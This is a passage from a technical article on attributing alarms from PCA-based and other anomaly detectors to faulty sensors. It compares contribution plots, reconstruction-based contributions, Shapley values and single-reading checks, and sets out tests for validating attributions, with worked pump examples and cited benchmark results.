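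### T², SPE and contribution plots

The encoder is PCA, fitted to data from normal operation. Let x be the standardised readings, and let the columns of P be the axes that the engineers keep. The latent values are then t = Pᵀx, so the encoder's W is Pᵀ. The kept axes reproduce part of the reading, PPᵀx, and leave a residual, x̃ = x − PPᵀx. Engineers monitor two scores:

T² = Σₗ tₗ²/λₗ

SPE = Σᵢ x̃ᵢ²

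Here λₗ is the variance of latent value l in normal data. T² measures deviation inside the retained subspace, so it rises when the plant's readings move unusually far in a direction they normally vary in, for example at very high load. SPE, the squared prediction error, measures deviation outside that subspace, so it rises when sensor readings stop varying together as they normally do. An alarm sounds when either score exceeds its limit, such as the level that 99% of normal readings stay below.

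A contribution plot is a bar chart that divides the score among the sensors. Common formulas for sensor i are:

- *T² contribution:* xᵢ(PΛ⁻¹Pᵀx)ᵢ, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the variances λₗ.
- *SPE contribution:* x̃ᵢ², the squared residual.

Each set of contributions adds up to its score. The T² formula is the equal split. The SPE formula is Garthwaite and Koch's rule, because the matrix M for SPE is its own square root. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013) write in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* that contribution plots are by far the most popular way to look for the cause of an alarm, because they are easy to compute and need no records of past faults.

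### Smearing

Suppose a pump has a flow meter and a pressure gauge. In normal operation, the flow falls by 2 units whenever the pressure rises by 1. PCA keeps the direction of this variation, (2, −1)/√5, and the residual direction is (1, 2)/√5. (These readings are centred but not standardised, because standardising only two sensors would give them weights of equal size. With three or more, the weights can differ even in standardised data.)

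If the pump is in its average state but the flow meter reads 1 too high, the readings are (1, 0) and the residual is (0.2, 0.4). The SPE contributions are 0.04 for the flow meter and 0.16 for the pressure gauge. They add up exactly to the SPE of 0.2, but the healthy gauge's contribution is four times that of the faulty meter. A larger error would not change this ratio, since an error of 10 would give contributions of 4 and 16.

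Engineers call this smearing. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues explain that it happens because PCA compresses all the readings into a few latent values and then expands them again, which mixes faulty and healthy sensors. Each residual is a weighted sum of every reading:

x̃ᵢ = (1 − Σₗ pᵢₗ²)xᵢ − Σⱼ(Σₗ pᵢₗpⱼₗ)xⱼ

where pᵢₗ is the weight of sensor i on axis l, and j runs over the other sensors. For the pump, the pressure's residual is 0.8 times the pressure plus 0.4 times the flow, so an error in the flow meter changes it. Smearing tends to be worse between correlated sensors because they have similar weights. It also depends on how many axes the engineers keep. A suppressor gets credit because the model uses it to cancel noise, whereas the pressure gauge gets credit for another sensor's error.

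The equal split multiplies each residual by its reading, which gives 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for the flow meter and 0 × 0.4 = 0 for the gauge. This identifies the faulty flow meter only because the pressure happens to be average. Suppose the true flow is 2 below average and the true pressure is 1 above, which is a normal combination. The flow meter still reads 1 too high, so the readings are (−1, 1). The residuals and the SPE stay the same, but the contributions become −0.2 for the flow meter and 0.4 for the gauge. The engineer would conclude that the faulty meter had lowered the score. SHAP with the average as its baseline would give the same numbers.

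### Reconstruction-based contributions

Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, propose measuring how far the score would fall if sensor i had whatever reading makes the score lowest. For a score of the form xᵀMx, lowering reading i by f changes the score by −2f(Mx)ᵢ + f²Mᵢᵢ. The best choice of f is (Mx)ᵢ/Mᵢᵢ, and the score then falls by

RBCᵢ = (Mx)ᵢ²/Mᵢᵢ.

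This differs from occlusion, which always resets the reading to its baseline. For SPE, (Mx)ᵢ is the residual, so the formula divides each squared residual by Mᵢᵢ. The pump's values are 0.04/0.2 = 0.2 and 0.16/0.8 = 0.2, a tie:

| Rule | Average pump: flow meter | Average pump: pressure gauge | With normal variation: flow meter | With normal variation: pressure gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared residual | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
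| Equal split | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Reconstruction-based | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The tie is correct because lowering either the flow reading by 1 or the pressure reading by 0.5 would restore the normal relationship. When two sensors have only one relationship between them, a break in it is not enough to identify which sensor is wrong. The two values add up to 0.4, twice the SPE, so this rule does not satisfy completeness.

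Alcala and Qin prove that if only one sensor deviates from its average, no other sensor has a larger reconstruction-based contribution. Let sensor j read f and all the others read 0. Then (Mx)ᵢ = fMᵢⱼ, which gives

RBCᵢ = f²Mᵢⱼ²/Mᵢᵢ and RBCⱼ = f²Mⱼⱼ.

M can be written as AᵀA, so Mᵢⱼ is the dot product of columns i and j of A, while Mᵢᵢ and Mⱼⱼ are the squared lengths of those columns. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Mᵢⱼ² ≤ MᵢᵢMⱼⱼ. Multiplying both sides by f²/Mᵢᵢ gives RBCᵢ ≤ RBCⱼ.

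The two are equal when the columns are parallel, as they always are if the score uses only one direction, like the pump's SPE. *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho, 2017) proves the same for T² with one retained axis. Every sensor then has the same reconstruction-based contribution for any reading, so the method cannot isolate a fault.

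The guarantee is less useful than it sounds because, as Van den Kerkhof and colleagues point out, an engineer can find the faulty sensor by looking at the readings if every healthy sensor reads exactly average. The equal split is also guaranteed to be right in that case. The guarantee holds approximately for very large faults, but those are easy to see as well.

### Modest faults

To test smaller faults, Alcala and Qin simulated six sensors driven by three underlying variables plus noise. They added 2,000 faults, each of a random size between 0 and 5, to randomly chosen sensors. SPE detected 78.4% of the faults and T² detected 25.7%. For the faults SPE detected, the table shows how often the faulty sensor had the largest contribution. The standard contributions are squares for all three scores. The combined score is the sum of SPE and T², each divided by its alarm limit.

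| Score being divided | Standard contributions | Reconstruction-based |
|---|---|---|
| SPE | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| T² | 46.8% | 57.6% |
| Combined | 95.3% | 97.9% |

Reconstruction helped in every row, but the choice of score mattered more. Standard contributions to the combined score did better than reconstruction-based contributions to SPE alone.

The differences were larger on real flight data. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* used recordings from 18 sensors on a light aircraft. The researchers fitted PCA to five flights, then added constant errors to the airspeed readings from four others. The table shows the percentage of readings in which the airspeed sensor ranked first:

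| Airspeed error | SPE, standard | SPE, reconstruction-based | T², standard | T², reconstruction-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 29.7% | 21.8% | 0.5% | 41.8% |
| 2 m/s | 29.4% | 65.3% | 5.6% | 76.2% |
| 3 m/s | 34.4% | 89.9% | 13.6% | 90.0% |

Choosing a sensor at random would be right 5.6% of the time, so the standard T² contributions were worse than guessing for the smallest error. Reconstruction was much more accurate overall, but for SPE it was less accurate than the standard contributions at 1 m/s.

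Using readings from more than one moment made it easier to identify the faulty sensor. When the PCA model also included the readings from the previous second, the reconstruction-based T² contributions identified the correct sensor 87.1% of the time for an error of 1 m/s. The researchers also tried a filter that raises a sensor's suspicion level each time it ranks first and lowers it otherwise. For an error of 0.75 m/s, the filter increased the success rate from about 67% to about 94%. The researchers assumed that the fault had already been detected, and these results are for the airspeed sensor only.

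### Looking at one sensor at a time

A much simpler method is to use T² and SPE only to raise the alarm, then check which reading is furthest from its average. This avoids smearing because each sensor's deviation is calculated without the other sensors' readings.

Van den Kerkhof and colleagues compared this method with the equal split, the squared rule and reconstruction. They simulated six sensors driven by three underlying variables and fitted PCA to 2,000 normal readings. They then added errors between 0.1 and 4 to one or two randomly chosen sensors, with 3,000 faulty readings for each error size.

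With one faulty sensor and small errors, the reconstruction-based contributions to SPE did best, and the equal split also beat the single readings. With large errors, all three identified the faulty sensor nearly 100% of the time. With two faulty sensors, the single readings did best overall. The equal split came next, probably because it multiplies by the reading itself. The squared residuals identified both faulty sensors at most 7% of the time, about the same as choosing two of the six at random (6.7%). Keeping two or four axes instead of the correct three often made the results worse, and in a real plant nobody knows the correct number.

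They advise engineers to use single readings to isolate faults unless the PCA axes have a clear physical meaning. If the axes do, engineers can find the abnormal latent value and investigate the corresponding part of the process.

Fuentes-García and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a broader comparison. They simulated tables with 100 rows and 10, 100 or 1,000 sensors, at three levels of correlation. They kept either one axis or enough axes to explain 75% of the variance, and altered one to three sensors at a time, for a total of 54,000 anomalies. For each method, they divided the average contribution of the altered sensors by that of the others, so a ratio of 1 means the altered sensors contributed no more on average than the rest.

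The squared single readings had the best ratios in most cases. The exception was SPE on tables with 100 sensors, where standard and reconstruction-based contributions did better. The advantage of single readings was large for T² but often small for SPE. Data from a simulated yeast fermentation and a computer network gave consistent results.

However, the way they created the anomalies favoured single readings. They pushed the chosen sensors further from their averages until T² or SPE reached twice its limit. By contrast, a sensor stuck near its average gives a reading that looks ordinary.

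The three-sensor pump from earlier shows that neither approach is always better. The pump's score is the squared length of z, where z₁ is temperature minus pressure and z₂ is pressure plus flow. In the first case below, the pump is in its average state but two sensors read too high. In the second, the pressure and flow readings are correct but the thermometer is stuck. Each cell lists the values for temperature, pressure and flow.

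| Method | Temperature reads 3 too high, pressure 1 too high | Thermometer stuck at its average |
|---|---|---|
| Single readings | 3, 1, 0 | 0, 2, −2 |
| Equal split | 6, −1, 0 | 0, 4, 0 |
| Reconstruction-based | 4, 0.5, 1 | 4, 2, 0 |

In the first case, only the single readings rank both faulty sensors above the healthy flow meter. In the second, only reconstruction ranks the thermometer first. An engineer should therefore look at both rankings and, if they disagree, check the sensors at the top of each.

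### Other remedies

*Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) computes Shapley values by filling in absent features with their expected values under PCA, given the known features. The test used 11 specifications of cars, such as weight and engine size. In each of 957 trials, Takeishi replaced one value for one car with the largest value of that feature in the test set. Shapley values ranked the altered feature first in only 48.4% of trials, but squared residuals did so in just 31.6%. The altered feature was among the top three in 80.1% of trials with Shapley values and 60.5% with squared residuals.

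Shapley values can also smear a fault onto a correlated sensor. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and added an error only to the second. They scored each group of sensors by how improbable its readings would be in normal operation, and declared a sensor faulty if its Shapley value exceeded a threshold. As the error grew, the probability of wrongly declaring the first sensor faulty approached 1.

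This happens because the faulty reading also enters the healthy sensor's Shapley value. If the two sensors have equal variances and correlation ρ, and the healthy one reads exactly average, the healthy sensor gets ρ²/2 of the score, ignoring constants. That is 32% when ρ is 0.8. As the error grows, the healthy sensor's Shapley value eventually exceeds any fixed threshold. Ranking the sensors would have worked better than using a threshold. With only two sensors, the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between their individual scores, so they rank the same as when each is scored alone.

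In *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, Fang and Blum (2026) repeated the comparison with scores that also use knowledge of what an attack looks like. They proved that for independent sensors, the Shapley value is no better than the sensor's individual score. For two strongly correlated sensors with a constant error added to the first, the Shapley value was better if the correlation was positive and worse if it was negative.

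**Sparse corrections.** Reconstruction corrects one sensor at a time, which is a drawback when several are faulty. Some later methods look for a small set of corrections, f, by minimising

(x − f)ᵀM(x − f) + λΣᵢ|fᵢ|,

where the penalty λ favours solutions in which most corrections are 0. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation*, warn that these methods become less accurate when sensors are highly correlated.

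The pump with two faulty sensors shows how this can go wrong. Lowering the temperature by 3 and the pressure by 1 restores both normal relationships, with corrections that total 4. Lowering the temperature by 2 and the flow by 1 also restores them, with corrections that total only 3. With a small penalty, the method therefore selects the second solution and flags the healthy flow meter as faulty.

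Chen, Zeng and colleagues propose adding knowledge about the plant, such as which sensors belong to the same equipment or which are known to work. If the engineer knows that the flow meter works, its correction must be 0, and the only corrections that restore both relationships are the true errors of 3 and 1.

### Contribution plots today

Despite these problems, researchers still use contributions in new systems. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) applies them to sensor readings recorded as curves over time. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) gives each component of its model its own threshold, based on the contributions seen in normal operation. This helps when some contributions are always larger than others, but it does not remove smearing. Alcala and Qin had already derived such limits for reconstruction-based contributions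 and concluded that these limits could not identify the faulty sensor, because a fault also raises the contributions of healthy sensors.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, use contributions to inform language models that manage faults in a simulated acetone plant. Their PCA monitor reduces 42 features, including measurements and controller outputs, to 23 latent values. It ranks the features by

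max(T² contribution, 0)/(T² limit) + (SPE contribution)/(SPE limit).

The T² part is the equal split with negative values set to 0. The SPE part is the squared residual, the rule that attributed the fault to the pressure gauge.

The system's task is to choose the right fault from a catalogue of the plant's known faults. A fixed set of rules ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios, which had one to three faults each. The language models GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini did so in 15 and 18, and all three methods always had a true fault among their top three. The diagnosis also used alarms, pump failures and the state of the controllers, so the test does not show how well contributions would work alone. The task is also easier than finding a faulty sensor from contributions, because a contribution from a neighbouring sensor may still point to the right equipment.

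One of their tests shows why it helps to look at the contributions early. When a pressure sensor began to read too low, SPE confirmed the fault within a minute, and the pressure measurements dominated the contributions. T² rose later, after the controllers had responded to the false reading and disturbed the plant. By then, a healthy sensor could have a large contribution because it was correctly measuring an abnormal plant.

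## How to test an attribution before relying on it

A wrong attribution looks just as convincing as a right one, so anyone who plans to act on attributions should test the method that produces them. The five tests below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

| Step | Test | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add up the contributions and compare the total with the score minus the score at the baseline | The formula leaves out part of the score, or the rule does not satisfy completeness |
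| 2 | Compare the contributions with exact Shapley values on a few features | The encoder or the scoring step is not what the formula assumes |
| 3 | Plant anomalies with known culprits | The attribution does not lead to the cause of an alarm, even if it describes the score correctly |
| 4 | Delete and restore features in order of attribution, then in random order | The ranking does not predict how the score responds to changes |
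| 5 | Refit the model and compare the rankings | The ranking depends on the training run or the sample of records |

### Sums and exact Shapley values

Running the sum check on a few dozen records helps to locate the mistake, because different mistakes produce different patterns of gaps. If the gap is the same for every record, someone probably forgot to subtract the score at the baseline. If the total is always twice a squared-length score, the software is probably using gradient times input. A gap that varies irregularly suggests that the formula omits part of the scoring step. The record from the study of diseased trees would have failed this check, and the study reported neither this check nor any of the other tests.

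Passing proves little. Sarpong and Commey point out that any method built to satisfy completeness passes automatically.

The comparison with Shapley values can use a record that differs from the baseline in only ten features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so computing the exact Shapley values requires 1,024 scores. Except for rounding, these values should match the read-off contributions if the score is linear, or the equal-split contributions if it is a squared length. Sampled SHAP values are less useful because a small mismatch could be sampling error.

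An engineer can run the same test on a model with hundreds of features by sorting the features into ten groups and switching each group as a unit. For both kinds of score, a group's Shapley value equals the sum of its members' contributions. For example, the pump's squared-length score is 4 with only the temperature at its actual value, 1 with only the pressure and flow at theirs, and 1 with all three. The Shapley value of the pressure and flow together is the average of 1 − 0 and 1 − 4, which is −1. This equals the sum of their separate contributions, −1 and 0.

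If the numbers don't match, the calculation may include a threshold, a clipped value or a neural network. In that case, the exact Shapley values still describe the score, but the read-off attribution does not.

### Planting anomalies

The next test is to alter some features in normal records that the model did not see in training, and check where the attribution ranks those features. Some of the changes should be large shifts in a single feature. Others should break a correlation while leaving each value ordinary, which is easy to do by copying one feature's value from a different normal record.

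Diop breaks correlations in a more controlled way, by moving several features together in the direction where normal data vary least. Suppose the pump's temperature and pressure have a correlation of 0.9. Raising the temperature by 1.06 standard deviations and lowering the pressure by the same amount moves the reading 1.5 units in that direction. Normal readings have a standard deviation of only 0.32 in that direction, so the reading is 4.7 standard deviations out, although neither value looks unusual by itself.

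A convenient measure is the attribution-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered feature ranks above a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. It should be computed only on records that the detector flags, since the others have no alarm to explain. If the altered feature is correlated with only one other feature, both should count as altered, because it is impossible to tell from the readings which of them changed.

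When the attribution misses the responsible features, the exact Shapley values help to explain why. If they identify those features, the read-off rule is at fault. If they don't, the score itself may be spreading attribution to other features, as in smearing, and the engineer should try reconstruction or single readings instead.

I would also rank the features by their distance from the average, which requires no model. If the attribution doesn't identify the responsible features better than that ranking does, the encoder's weights aren't helping to find them.

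### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test replaces features with their baseline values one at a time, starting with the largest attribution, and records the score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the actual values in the same order, so the score should rise quickly if the ranking is good. Features with negative contributions go last, because removing them should raise the score.

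The deletion and insertion curves need a random ranking for comparison. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) measured the gap between the attribution's curve and a random one for 30 sales series, and tested whether the average gap differed from zero. Over five random seeds, the deletion gap ranged from 0.216 to 0.263 and the insertion gap from 0.269 to 0.284, with every p-value below 0.005. However, *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) found that the average insertion scores of SHAP and MAPLE, another post-hoc method, were worse than random.

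**Masked inputs may be unlike real data.** In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja argue that deletion tests are too unreliable to use, for two reasons. First, nobody knows how to delete something cleanly. A replacement value such as 0 may leave some of the information in place or disturb something else. Second, the altered inputs may be unlike any real data, and a highly nonlinear model can behave unpredictably on them, so a low score after deletion may be uninformative about the original input. Their paper is about concept-based explanations of image models, but both objections come from research on feature attribution.

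The problem is worse for anomaly detectors, because they are designed to give high scores to inputs unlike normal data. The pump's reading of (2, 1, −1) has a squared-length score of 1. Setting any one or two of its features to their average values leaves the score at 1 or raises it, to as much as 5. If a test caps its curves at the original score, as Diop's does, every ranking of these three features gets the same result.

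Which method scores best can also depend on the replacement value. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear models. If the test replaces features with 0, the best methods include gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion, which all use the feature's value. If the test adds random noise instead, the best methods are gradient saliency and a smoothed version of it, which use only the slope. In the paper's experiments on photographs, changing the replacement considerably changed the ranking of more than 15 methods by deletion score.

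The insertion rankings were more stable, but this was because about 80% of the score came from images very unlike real ones. The test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, so according to the paper it favours methods that make the image look real again in the fewest steps. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) adds that the number of features changed per step also affects what the test measures. Anyone who reports a deletion or insertion result should therefore state the replacement value and the step size.

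In tabular data, a simple remedy is to replace deleted values with values from similar records. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) does this when calculating Shapley values. It keeps some features at their actual values, finds the records closest on those features, and takes the remaining values from them. The same procedure works in a deletion test.

Consider again the pump whose thermometer is stuck at 0 while the pressure is 2 and the flow is −2, for a score of 4. Suppose that in normal records the temperature always equals the pressure and the flow is always its negative. The table shows the score after deleting one feature:

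| Deleted feature | Filled with the average | Filled from the closest normal records |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 4 | 0 |
| Pressure | 4 | 2 |
| Flow | 8 | 5 |

If we replace deleted readings with averages, deleting the faulty one appears to have no effect, because the thermometer is stuck at exactly its average. Filling in the missing temperature from similar records instead gives 2, the value that fits the pressure and flow, and the score falls to 0. An attribution that ranks the thermometer first then does well on the test.

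This method has drawbacks. An anomaly may have no close neighbours, especially when most of its features are still in place. If two sensors are nearly identical, deleting one has little effect because the other supplies the missing value. The test also no longer measures the effect of changing one input by hand, so it is better for finding faults than for auditing the model.

**Preparing the model for masked inputs.** An older remedy, ROAR, retrains the model on data with the top-ranked features deleted. However, the pattern of deletions can reveal the right answer, and each explanation method requires its own retraining. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) instead fine-tunes the model once on inputs with random parts missing. During the test, it never deletes a larger share of an input than was missing during fine-tuning.

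The F-Fidelity paper compared the tests by adding increasing amounts of noise to explanations from established methods, so that the correct order of quality was known, and checking how well each test recovered that order. On boiler fault data, with 20 measurements over 36 time steps, the tests kept the top-ranked parts of the input and deleted from the rest. The correlation with the correct order was 0.22 for the plain deletion test, 0.36 for ROAR and 0.86 for F-Fidelity. In one experiment on photographs, with explanations from Grad-CAM, the plain deletion test ranked the explanations in almost the reverse of the correct order.

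F-Fidelity's weakness is that it tests the fine-tuned model instead of the one in use. It also requires labelled classes, so it would need adapting for a detector trained only on normal records. For video, *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and regenerates the input, using a random deletion of the same size for comparison.

Adding noise to an attribution is a good check on any deletion test. If the result does not get worse, the test can't distinguish good attributions from bad ones. Kumar and Ahuja found one such measure, which still gave a perfect result after they replaced the importance of every concept with a random number.

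### Refitting the model

The final test is to retrain the whole model with at least five random seeds and explain the same records each time. A PCA encoder has no random starting point, so the test is to refit it on random resamples of the training records instead. *RoSHAP* (2026) uses such resamples to estimate how much each feature's attribution varies, because different seeds, data splits and fitting procedures can change a ranking substantially.

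*The Attribution Impossibility* gives a simple test for two features. Subtract one attribution from the other in each of the M refits, then calculate

Z = |mean difference| / (standard deviation of the differences / √M).

The order of the two features is unreliable if Z is below 1.96. Suppose five refits give differences of 0.8, −0.5, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.3. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.54, so Z is 0.82. By the paper's formula, the order would reverse in about 36% of refits.

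The paper treats pairs with a Z above 1.96 as stable, but that threshold is too low for only five refits. By the same formula, a pair with a Z of 1.96 would still reverse in about 19% of refits. Reducing that to 2.5% requires a Z of about 4.4.

In the paper's survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had unstable rankings. The survey did not cover linear encoders, but the paper also derives a lower bound for linear regression. With n records, noise variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between two standardised features, the variance of the difference between their fitted weights is at least 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)). For 100 records, a noise variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.995, the standard deviation of that difference is at least 2. If the features were uncorrelated, the lower bound would be 0.14.

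The survey used rankings averaged over many records. The paper argues that rankings for single records are usually at least as unstable, so a stable average does not guarantee a stable explanation for one alarm. It proposes averaging the attributions over 25 or more refits and reporting a tie where features cannot be separated. The average is steadier, but it no longer describes the model that raised the alarm.

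If the scores also change between refits, the detector itself is unstable. If only the attributions change, the engineer can add up the contributions of correlated features, as with the pump's two thermometers.

### WAND

Diop's work on WAND, the projection-based detector from earlier sections, is the closest direct experiment on attributions read from linear directions. WAND projects each record onto 1,024 random directions and onto each feature's own axis. This projection is a linear encoder with the directions as the rows of W.

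The scoring step is nonlinear. In each direction, WAND measures how far the record's projection is from the median, in units of the typical deviation, then subtracts a threshold of about 4 or 5 and sets any negative result to 0. An additional rule catches points in the gaps between clusters. The score is a weighted sum of these excesses, with more weight on directions in which some record is unusually extreme.

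The attribution to feature j is

aⱼ = Σₖ ωₖ τₖ |uₖⱼ| |xⱼ − mⱼ|,

where τₖ is the record's excess in direction k, ωₖ is the weight of that direction, uₖⱼ is the direction's entry for feature j, and mⱼ is the feature's median. WAND then divides the attributions by their total. A second version multiplies the slope of the score by the deviation from the median and takes the absolute value.

Diop tested both versions on synthetic data with 50, 100 or 200 correlated features, altering 3 or 6 of them in each anomaly. Diop also ran deletion and insertion tests on 33 real data sets. Diop used SHAP and LIME to explain the same WAND score, and used ECOD, which scores each feature separately, and Isolation Forest to explain their own scores. In the table, faithfulness is the average of the insertion curve minus the average of the deletion curve.

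| Method | Attribution-AUC, shifts | Attribution-AUC, broken correlations | Faithfulness | Extra queries per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAND, from the directions | 0.977 | 0.660 | 0.629 | 0 |
| WAND, from the gradient | 0.993 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0 |
| SHAP | 0.887 | 0.632 | 0.515 | 9,745 |
| LIME | 0.585 | 0.504 | 0.337 | 600 |
| ECOD | 0.968 | 0.635 | 0.290 | 0 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.498 | 0.499 | 0.031 | 0 |
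| Random ranking | – | – | −0.004 | 0 |

These results are good evidence that attributions read from directions can match or beat sampled SHAP values with very little computation. An explanation took 0.04 milliseconds from the directions and 230 with SHAP. But WAND scores much higher than SHAP only for shifts. For broken correlations, its 0.660 is barely better than SHAP's 0.632, and neither is far above chance. SHAP's lower scores may also come partly from sampling error. Comparing its sampled values with exact Shapley values on a few features would show whether they do.

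ECOD's results give reason to doubt how much the directions contribute. Its attributions ignore all correlations, yet it found the altered features almost as well as WAND did. Diop replies that ECOD barely detected the broken correlations, with a detection AUC of 0.53 against WAND's 0.91, so its explanations of them are irrelevant. That is a good reason to prefer WAND as a detector, but once WAND has raised an alarm, an engineer might find the altered features nearly as well by looking for the most extreme single readings.

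The faithfulness result is harder to trust because the test replaces deleted features with their medians, and WAND's formula also uses the medians as its reference. The formula gives 0 to any feature at its median, and replacing that feature with its median changes nothing, so the formula and the test agree by construction. With the stuck thermometer, any ranking that puts the thermometer first gets a faithfulness of −0.25, while rankings that put it last, as the formula does, get up to 0.25. SHAP and LIME have this built-in agreement with the test only if they also use the median as their reference.

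This probably doesn't explain WAND's whole advantage, since WAND also did better at finding planted shifts, a test that involved no masking. Diop acknowledges not trying other replacement values, and says the faithfulness test shows only consistency with WAND's own score. Replacing masked values with values from similar records would be a fairer test.

Diop also reports that WAND's two versions agree well, with an average rank correlation of 0.80. Both multiply by the distance from the median, so some agreement is inevitable.

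Like other rules based on absolute weights, WAND's formula does not satisfy completeness. An engineer can use its attributions to rank features, but not to determine how many points each feature contributed to the score or which features lowered it.

### Built-in attributions that failed

Isolation Forest was the second-best detector in Diop's comparison by average ROC-AUC, but its built-in attribution was close to random. The detector isolates points by splitting the data on randomly chosen features, and unusual points need fewer splits. To attribute each flagged point, Diop counted the features the trees had split on, giving more weight to early splits. The random choice of features probably explains the poor result, since many splits have nothing to do with what makes the point unusual. Diop did not test DIFFI, a more elaborate attribution method for the same detector.

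*Detect, Explain, Interpret* found a similar gap between detection and explanation in data from real machines. Its benchmark contains 215 recordings of a distributed storage system, each with 171 measurements taken every minute for about 18 hours. In 132 of the recordings, engineers disconnected disks, cut off or slowed down servers, or killed storage processes ("nodes"). They labelled the measurements of the components they had targeted.

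The benchmark compared 18 detectors and used three strong ones for the explanation test: CNN, which predicts the next values; OmniAnomaly, which reconstructs the data; and KMeansAD, which measures the distance to the centre of a cluster. For each detector, the benchmark ranked the measurements by their share of the anomaly score. The table gives the NDCG, which is higher when labelled measurements are near the top of the ranking and is 1 for a perfect ranking.

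| Fault | Labelled measurements, average | CNN | KMeansAD | OmniAnomaly | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disk | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Several disks at once | 12 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Several disks at different times | 11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| One server | 47 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Several servers at different times | 94 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
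| Slowed server | 47 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Nodes on one server | 47 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Nodes on several servers at once | 101 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Nodes on several servers at different times | 115 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

(For nodes failing on several servers at once, the paper's main text gives an average of 140 labelled measurements instead of 101.)

Only 7 of the 27 results beat the random ranking, and none by more than 0.03. The other columns can only be interpreted by comparison with the random column. For example, OmniAnomaly scores 0.60, but guessing scores 0.57 because more than half of the measurements carry the label.

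KMeansAD's result is the most relevant to linear encoders. The squared distance from a cluster centre is exactly the sum of one squared difference per measurement, so attributions based on it can pass the sum check and still find the fault no better than guessing.

The labels may make the attributions look worse than they are. The labels cover only the components that the engineers targeted, but a server failure also disturbs measurements across the rest of the system. A detector that responded to those disturbances would be graded lower even if its attributions described its score perfectly. Disk failures have the opposite problem, because the system is designed to tolerate them and they barely change the measurements. The benchmark tested only this simple way of dividing the score, so other attribution methods might do better on the same detectors.
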